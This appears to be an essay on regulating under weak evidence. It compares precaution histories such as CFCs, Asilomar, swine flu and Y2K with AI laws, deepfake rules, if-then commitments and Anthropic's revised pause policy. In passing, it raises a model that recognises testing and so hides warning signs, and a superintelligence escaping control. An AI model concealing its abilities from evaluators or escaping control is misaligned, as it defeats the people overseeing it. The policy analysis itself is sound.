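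The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. But in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman, who had led the team that reported the ozone hole, credited good fortune more than good judgement. Companies also found substitutes faster than many had expected. If they had not, governments might have let the deadlines slip.

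Biologists acted earlier, on even less evidence. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could cause disease. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

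Researchers then tested the danger directly. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The agency began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s and soon exempted most experiments. The rules had delayed some research, including work on cancer viruses. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to think the appeal had been a mistake. But the delay lasted only a few years, and the scientists could not have known beforehand that the tests would be reassuring.

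### The European Environment Agency's cases

The best-known collection of such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Experts on 14 hazards gave the date of the first warning and explained how people responded. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. In 2001 the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die of asbestos cancer over the next 50 years, because the disease takes decades to appear. The collection also counts the response to CFCs as late, although others cite it as the great success of early action. The treaty came thirteen years after the warning, which was quick for a treaty, but some people developed skin cancer because of the delay.

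These cases cannot show how often warnings prove right, because the editors chose well-known hazards. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the collection, Maynard agreed that officials should have paid more attention in some cases but found others less clear. The agency had also looked for false alarms and invited industry to suggest some, but judged none strong enough to include.

The second collection, European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to fill the gap. For it, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find health and environmental precautions that somebody had called needless. They sorted the resulting 88 cases as follows:

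| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were mass vaccination against swine flu, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and extra maize planting in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

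Their figures don't support such a strong conclusion. To count a case as a false alarm, they required at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Science rarely provides that, and they note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as "probably not" carcinogenic. If half of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the study also called risks real too readily, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. The list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which US food regulators regard as safe.

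The figure of 4 out of 88 is also not a rate of regulatory error, because the sample consists of complaints about regulation. The study mainly tests whether the people complaining were right, and in many cases they were wrong. Their lists of needless scares included global warming, the lung cancer risk from second-hand smoke, and the destruction of the ozone layer.

It can also be reasonable to act on a warning that turns out to be false. In January 1976 a dozen soldiers at a US Army base fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000. No pandemic came, and the programme cost roughly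 $225 million, including lawsuits.

The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, Ford's programme was worth its planned cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, and its final cost if the chance was above about 11.5%. Experts had good reason to put the chance higher, since every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. But the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Doing so would have avoided most of the side effects, at the risk of distributing the vaccine too late.

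### Precautions that may have done harm

Hansen and Tickner do not count nuclear power as a false alarm, because reactor accidents and radioactive waste are real hazards. But a precaution against a real hazard can still do more harm than good. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down working reactors and burned more coal and gas in their place. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It found that the total cost of the phase-out far exceeded the benefits of avoiding accidents and waste.

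The evidence about new reactors is less clear. Critics blame public fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for ending reactor construction in the United States and leaving the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline began earlier. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Fear of accidents may have raised construction costs, but it cannot explain the whole decline.

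Genetically modified crops are among Hansen and Tickner's unsettled cases. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that delays to Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice enriched to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready for farmers, but the first version contained little of the nutrient, and breeders were still struggling with yields in 2014. Regulation and protest therefore caused only part of the delay.

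Supporters of precaution reply that researchers had not looked hard enough for harm. According to the European Environment Agency, only 1% of the $1.8 billion that the US Department of Agriculture spent on biotechnology research between 1992 and 2002 went to studying risks. In 2009, 26 American academics complained that seed companies were restricting their research. These were good reasons to fund more studies and give researchers access to the seeds, but they became weaker reasons to keep crops off the market as reassuring results accumulated.

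### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, power stations and hospital equipment might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost of preparing at about $100 billion. When the date came, very little went wrong.

Some people concluded that engineers had fixed the Y2K bug, others that it had never been a serious problem. There is evidence for both views. The fault was certainly real, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. An uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women. But Italy, Russia and other countries that had prepared much less also avoided disaster. They may have relied less on computers, or benefited from corrected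 software that others had paid for. Many of the remaining faults were probably minor, and staff probably repaired them within days.

The comparison between countries suggests that the most expensive programmes spent too much on unimportant systems, but not that they should have spent nothing. A bank or an air traffic controller could not safely have waited to see what failed. In 2001 edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* listed the problem among possible false alarms for the European Environment Agency to examine. The problem is not among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, which concern health and the environment.

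### Why the famous cases mislead

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are true, and governments act effectively on half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Ten disasters follow. A historian who studies them will find that each followed an ignored warning and may conclude that governments should act on every warning, although 80% of the warnings were false. Governments will also have taken 50 precautions after which the predicted disaster did not occur. Ten of those precautions prevented a disaster, but a critic may count all 50 as waste.

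People will forget most of the 40 false warnings that governments ignored. Hansen and Tickner mention a few, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, but exclude them because they are studying regulation. Any estimate of how often warnings are right should include them.

A better method is to start with a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources* of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, describes such an attempt. Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in 1977, and checked the warnings against later science. Eighteen were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, the true share of valid warnings could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%, and the list includes only warnings that became prominent. Mazur's count is still the best figure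 here, and it doesn't support the claim that scares are usually false or that false alarms are rare.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning proved true. Mazur warns that acting on a false alarm wastes money and damages the credibility regulators may need for the next risk.

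### How far these cases apply to AI

AI changes much faster than most of the technologies in these cases, so governments are unlikely to have the 13 years they took to agree to limit CFCs. The biologists at Asilomar moved quickly enough, but they were a small community that depended largely on public grants, so the agency that funded them could enforce its rules. AI companies compete for customers and raise most of their money privately, which makes a voluntary pause harder to keep.

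Harms also differ in how easily people can reverse them. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and asbestos kills long after exposure. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. The European Environment Agency describes three chemicals that regulators acted on quickly, after four to seven cases each of rare cancer or damaged fertility. A sudden AI catastrophe might happen without any such early cases.

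AI resembles leaded petrol more than ozone in who controls the evidence. The leaded petrol industry did nearly all the research on its product from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators largely depended on what the industry told them. Independent scientists could measure ozone from the ground, from balloons and from aircraft. Most outsiders can test AI models only after release. AI differs from tobacco in that cigarette makers denied the danger of their product, while several AI companies publicise the danger of theirs. Companies that warn about AI may still play down particular faults in their own products.

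Predictions of an AI takeover don't rest on a theory as testable as the chemistry of CFCs. The weaknesses that AI found in the internet's cryptography are much more like the year 2000 problem, because companies are replacing software before it fails. If they finish in time and no attack follows, some people will call the expense a waste. The companies could answer them by publishing the flaws once the old systems are out of use, so anyone could check whether an attack would have worked.

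## AI rules adopted before the harm, and measures suited to weak evidence

US states have passed laws on election deepfakes without waiting for proof that deepfakes could swing an election. Five states had such laws before 2024, and 20 more passed them between January 2024 and the spring of 2025, according to *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for these laws. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* reported a total of 31 states in July 2026, so at least six acted after the quiet elections of 2024.

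More states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes, which have clear victims, than on political ones. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* lists 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 with laws on political deepfakes as of January 2026.

### What the election laws require

Most of the election laws require a label. In California, political committees must use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the tool and the time of creation. Many of the laws apply only in the 90 days before an election. They usually exempt satire and anything a reasonable viewer would not believe is real.

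Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026).

The argument for acting early was about timing. Public Citizen's *Tracker* warns that someone could release a fake hours before a vote, too late to debunk it. If that happened, the first good evidence might be a spoiled election, so a legislature would gain little by waiting.

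The FCC had an easier task because it had a real case and a statute that already covered the conduct. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls, it ruled that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 telephone law, so callers generally need consent to use one. It later fined Steve Kramer under another old rule, which bars falsifying a caller's number in order to do harm. This is the best deepfake example for people like Casado who would rely on existing law, but the ruling covers only phone calls. Federal law still does not regulate AI likenesses in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

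### The courts and the evidence

Governor Newsom signed two deepfake laws less than two weeks before vetoing SB 1047. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive AI content about elections. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies with AI, sued the day Newsom signed them. The satire site Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble sued later. *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), posted by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, reports that a federal judge blocked AB 2839 within about two weeks and struck down both laws in August 2025.

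The judge rejected AB 2655 because a federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the ruling did not depend on how dangerous deepfakes are. AB 2839 failed on free speech grounds, where the evidence did matter. A US state that restricts political speech because of its content has to show a serious problem and a law no broader than the problem requires. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, the Supreme Court held that the state bears the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". For restrictions on speech, American courts therefore start from nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that a court also struck down a similar law in Hawaii.

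Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes has so far survived on procedural grounds, in two decisions that did not settle whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the subject's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It covers anyone who "reasonably should know" that the item is fake, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). In February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the state legislator who sued had waited 16 months to ask, which undercut the claim of urgency. X had also failed to win an early ruling because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects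 X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

In the Minnesota case, the state's expert on the dangers of deepfakes drafted a declaration with the help of an AI model, which invented some of the citations. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* reports that the court thought this cast doubt on the whole declaration.

Nobody has counted the lawful jokes people held back because of these laws. The visible drawback is years of litigation, mostly over bans and removal requirements rather than labeling requirements.

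### Why most AI ads carried no label

By 4 September 2026, 69% of the AI ads that researchers had found in the midterm campaign had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). On average, about 60% more was spent on an unlabelled ad than on a labelled one. By 11 October, about 160 of 220 ads (73%) were unlabelled.

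This 73% is not a rate of lawbreaking. Greenwood reports that the ads ran in 34 states and that only 30 states require any kind of disclaimer, so at least four of the 34 had no rule to break. Kansas and Missouri are examples, according to *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026). Where a state has a rule, it may not cover the ad. A rule that applies only in the 90 days before an election did not take effect for the November election until 5 August, though primaries had windows of their own. Many laws apply only to realistic and deceptive content, which excludes an AI-made handshake. Many also bind campaigns but not ordinary social media users, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

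Some ads that omit an AI disclosure appear to break the law. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani discredit themselves. Small text names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but omits the mention of AI that New York law requires. The state's Democrats filed a complaint about the ad in August (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*).

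Oregon's 2024 disclosure law for AI campaign ads shows how hard borderline cases are to judge. It was first tested this year, when the state opened two investigations. One concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who ran for Congress and posted a video of the governor, with glowing red eyes, and a congresswoman, with claws, menacing children in a Satanic ritual. The video had more than 300,000 views. The law covers only what a "reasonable person" would take for a real event, and it exempts satire, so Lockwood may well win. When VanderHart (2026) described the case in July in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, Lockwood had already lost the primary and the state was still investigating. The maximum fine is $10,000, which a well-funded campaign could treat as a minor expense.

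Nobody has published a comparison of how often ads carry a label where the law requires one and where it doesn't, which would show whether the laws work. Researchers could make that comparison using Wesleyan's list. If the 220 ads split evenly between the two groups, a gap of about 12 percentage points in labeling rates would be hard to attribute to chance.

There is some evidence that labels affect viewers. FiftyPlusOne reports that when the political consultants' association tested AI disclaimers on real and fake videos, voters were much more distrustful of a video that carried one. That distrust is useful against a fake monologue, but it also penalises an artificial handshake and gives campaigns a good reason to leave the label off.

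I think the labelling laws were reasonable to adopt, because they impose little burden and legislatures can repeal them. But they did not stop campaigns from running a large number of unlabelled AI ads, and nobody has yet shown that they prevented any deception. The bans are harder to defend on this record, since they restrict far more speech and their benefit is just as unproven.

### Laws against catastrophic risk

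SB 1047 would have applied to a much smaller group, the developers of the largest models, and required much more of them. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or an attack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued a developer that failed to do so.

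Companies would have chosen most of the protocol's contents. But the duty of care depended on developers being able to learn from tests which models were dangerous and what precautions would be enough. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he doubted that cost and computing power were good ways to select those models.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no yearly audit, no shutdown rule and no general duty to prevent a catastrophe.

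New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

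| Law | Status in December 2026 | Evidence it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Tests can tell a developer which models are dangerous and what care is enough |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers know things about the risks that the public does not |
| RAISE Act | Due to start in January 2027 | The same as SB 53 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Training computation roughly tracks danger, and developers can find and reduce the risks |
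| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not passed | Superintelligence would probably escape control, and officials can recognise its precursors |

SB 53 takes the least evidence to justify, and Casper and colleagues' point about hidden information is nearly enough. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can support the law, because it mainly produces information. It should also provide some evidence for judging the law itself, since from 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of the incidents companies report.

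The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, requires the most evidence. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Someone who accepts Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk has a strong reason to consider the bill, but would also need to believe a US ban could work while other countries continue development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the listed traits would also cover systems already in use. If so, the bill would restrict far more than its title suggests.

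Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A reporting law seems much more likely than a ban.

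### Ranking the measures

The table lists common measures roughly in order of how much they cost and how hard they are to reverse, from least to most. The last two columns give what a fair-minded supporter and a fair-minded critic might each want to see before a measure is adopted.

| Measure | Main cost | Ease of reversal | Enough for a supporter | Enough for a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Some unfounded complaints | Easy | Staff know of risks that outsiders cannot see | Existing employment law has failed such staff |
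| Incident reporting | Staff time | Easy | Near misses came to light late or by accident | Earlier reports led someone to fix a fault |
| Disclosure | Staff time, some trade secrets | Easy, but published secrets stay public | Companies withhold test results that matter | Somebody uses what companies already publish |
| Outside testing | Delay, and the risk of leaks | Fairly easy | Outsiders find faults that companies missed | The tests predict harm outside the laboratory |
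| Safeguards, such as filters | Blocked legitimate work | Fairly easy | A developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability | A trial shows that the model clearly helps attackers |
| Licensing | Delay, and a barrier to newcomers | Hard | Independent tests confirm a dangerous ability | Serious harm has occurred and lighter rules failed |
| Pause | Lost benefits, and rivals who continue | Depends on a fixed end date | Abilities are growing faster than methods of control | Harm is close, and rivals would stop too |
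| Ban | All the benefits of the technology | Hard | Good reason to expect that nobody could control it | A demonstrated route to catastrophe that nothing less would block |

Much of the disagreement over evidence arises because people apply arguments suited to the measures at the bottom of this table to those at the top. Casado's demand for research on marginal risk makes good sense for licensing. But if it were applied to incident reporting, regulators would need the information before they could require the reports that supply it.

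The order is not fixed. A six-month pause on one kind of experiment may be less burdensome than a permanent licensing system. Filters cost little for a company that sells access to its model, but a developer that lets people download the model cannot enforce them. A rule requiring reliable filters could therefore amount to a ban on open release.

Some measures are worth taking even if AI adds no danger. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for sequences from dangerous viruses, which also hinders attackers who learned from textbooks rather than AI. Legal protection for outside researchers is another inexpensive measure. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the techniques testers use to bypass a model's safeguards, and in May 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for good-faith testing.

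### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues work out the top half of that table in detail. Their first goal is a public institute that studies AI risks and tests systems. Nine more are documents that a developer of a frontier system would have to produce:

- a registration of the system with the government
- a description of its intended uses, with basic facts such as its scale
- the company's own risk assessment
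- a risk assessment by an independent outsider
- a plan for reducing the risks
- regular reports on how people use the system after release
- an outline of its security
- an account of the company's computing power
- any procedure for shutting the system down

Two further goals are meant to make companies write honest documents. The public would get redacted copies and the authorities full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A company whose risk assessment looked less thorough than theirs would then have reason to fear a lawsuit. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

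"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a public AI governance institute. None of the jurisdictions it examined let courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its peers. California has since adopted versions of several of the other measures through SB 53.

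Casper and colleagues describe all fifteen as rules about process that do not depend on deciding which risks are real, but some impose a much greater burden than others. Registering a model means filling in a form, while a serious outside assessment can take specialists weeks and may delay a release. The election laws show that requiring labels on political material soon raises questions about free speech. A legislature that adopted the whole list on the ground that process rules are light would underestimate the burden of a few of them.

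### How reporting duties grow

Casper and colleagues respond to the fear that regulation will gradually expand, but they address only expansion through new legislation. Duties can also expand without anyone being persuaded that they should.

American banks have to report large cash transactions. The government set the threshold at $10,000 in the early 1970s and left it there for more than half a century, while inflation cut the dollar to less than a seventh of its earlier value. The rule came to cover more transactions without anyone voting to expand it, and banks ended up filing around 20 million reports a year, most of them about ordinary business.

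AI laws have the same weakness. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a few companies could reach when legislators chose it. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross it with models that are no longer exceptional. The law reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. It also has a state agency recommend updated definitions every year, though legislators still have to act on the recommendations.

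Critics also say that 50 states can each write a slightly different reporting form. A developer that must report an incident to California within 15 days and to New York within three days has to follow two procedures for one event. The expense is trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI but greater for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. The public is also worse off if officials receive more reports than they can read.

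These are good reasons to make thresholds adjustable and to require agencies to show how they have used the reports. They do little to justify collecting no reports, because a legislature that finds a reporting duty useless can repeal it and will have lost little.

### If-then commitments

People can agree in advance on what would justify the more expensive measures. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule to take a specified measure if a specified sign appears. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, cites an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. In his example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer should release it only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and should store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

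If the dangerous ability never appears, the costly measure never applies, and companies will have paid only for a plan and regular tests. Another reason to adopt the rule early is that a legislature that begins only when the sign appears may finish too late. Transformer supposes that a law takes 24 months to pass.

A commitment of this kind has five parts, and each can fail separately. Here is how a rule for biological risk might look:

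1. **Sign.** AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus.
2. **Measurement.** Every year an independent team runs a trial that compares beginners who have the best current models with beginners who have only the internet.
3. **Trigger.** The trial gives a result that the rule has defined in advance.
4. **Action.** Within 30 days, developers restrict detailed laboratory advice to users whose identity and workplace they have checked.
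5. **Enforcement.** A regulator can fine a developer that misses the deadline, and lifts the restriction if a later trial gives a reassuring result.

The third part, the trigger for action, is the most political. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the trigger were proof of danger, developers might have to act only when the whole interval lay above 1, and this result would not have required action. If the trigger were failure to prove safety, they might have to act unless the whole interval lay below 2. The same result would then have required action, because the data could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

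The choice of trigger also affects who wants better evidence. A company benefits from small trials if the trigger is proof of danger, because small trials rarely prove anything. If the trigger is failure to prove safety, the company has a reason to pay for a large trial. With success rates as low as those in 2025, a trial would need about 500 participants instead of 153 to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and even that would be enough only if the two groups did about equally well.

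If-then commitments assume that a warning sign will appear before the harm and that someone will notice it. A model that recognises when it is being tested could make the sign harder to detect, and a sudden jump in ability could leave no time to respond. These commitments suit a danger that grows in visible steps, such as help with laboratory work, better than one that might arrive all at once.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

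Transformer distinguishes three ways to enforce such commitments. Companies can make them voluntarily, the government can require companies to write their own and keep to them, or the government can write them itself. Transformer prefers the second approach, which SB 1047 took, and warns that companies under competitive pressure would ignore voluntary commitments.

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to hold back a model, and to pause training if necessary, when its safeguards fell short of the policy's requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

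This is a respectable argument about pauses. A pause by a single company may hurt it badly and remove little of the danger, so only a high probability of harm would justify one. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Anyone who relied on that promise has learned that a company can withdraw an if-then commitment when the promised action starts to look harmful to its business, which is when the commitment matters. Critics cited the decision against Anthropic in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported.

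Transformer's warning was only partly borne out, because Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of ignoring it. SB 53 was already in force and would not have prevented the change. The law penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework, but it allows the developer to amend the framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A legislature could require developers to give notice before weakening a commitment, or require a regulator to approve the change. Either rule would make companies more cautious about making commitments. For pauses, a joint commitment in which each company promises to stop if the others do addresses Anthropic's objection better than a stricter promise from one company, but it would need some way to check that the others had stopped.

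### Expiry dates, late starts and trials

Legislators can also make a law easier to correct by adding a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. This suits weak evidence because the law's supporters have to argue for it again when more is known.

An expiry date works only if somebody collects evidence before it arrives. California's first law on election deepfakes, passed in 2019, was due to expire at the start of 2023. In 2022 legislators extended it to 2027, although there had been hardly any election deepfakes to judge it by and nobody had the job of finding out whether it worked. An expiry date can also be dangerous, because a safeguard against a rare catastrophe might lapse after five years without one, which is very little evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary.

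Another method is to pass the law now and enforce it later. The EU gave developers of new general-purpose models a year after their duties began before they could be fined. New York's law takes effect about a year after signing. The delay lets officials write guidance and legislators fix mistakes, as New York's legislators did, and it is much shorter than the time needed to pass a new law. The drawback is a year without protection, which matters little for labeling rules but could matter a great deal for a fast-moving danger.

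The most neglected option is to build a trial into the rule. A state that required platforms to label AI-made political ads could have them show the label to a randomly chosen half of viewers for the first month, and then ask a sample from each half whether the events in the ad happened. With about 1,500 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35% in the share who believed something false. Half the viewers would see no label for a month, but most AI ads in 2026 had none.

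A trial like that wouldn't work for SB 53 because too few companies build frontier models. The officials who administer the law could still pick a fifth of the incident reports at random and check them against the companies' internal records. They could then use the share with serious omissions to judge how far to trust the rest.
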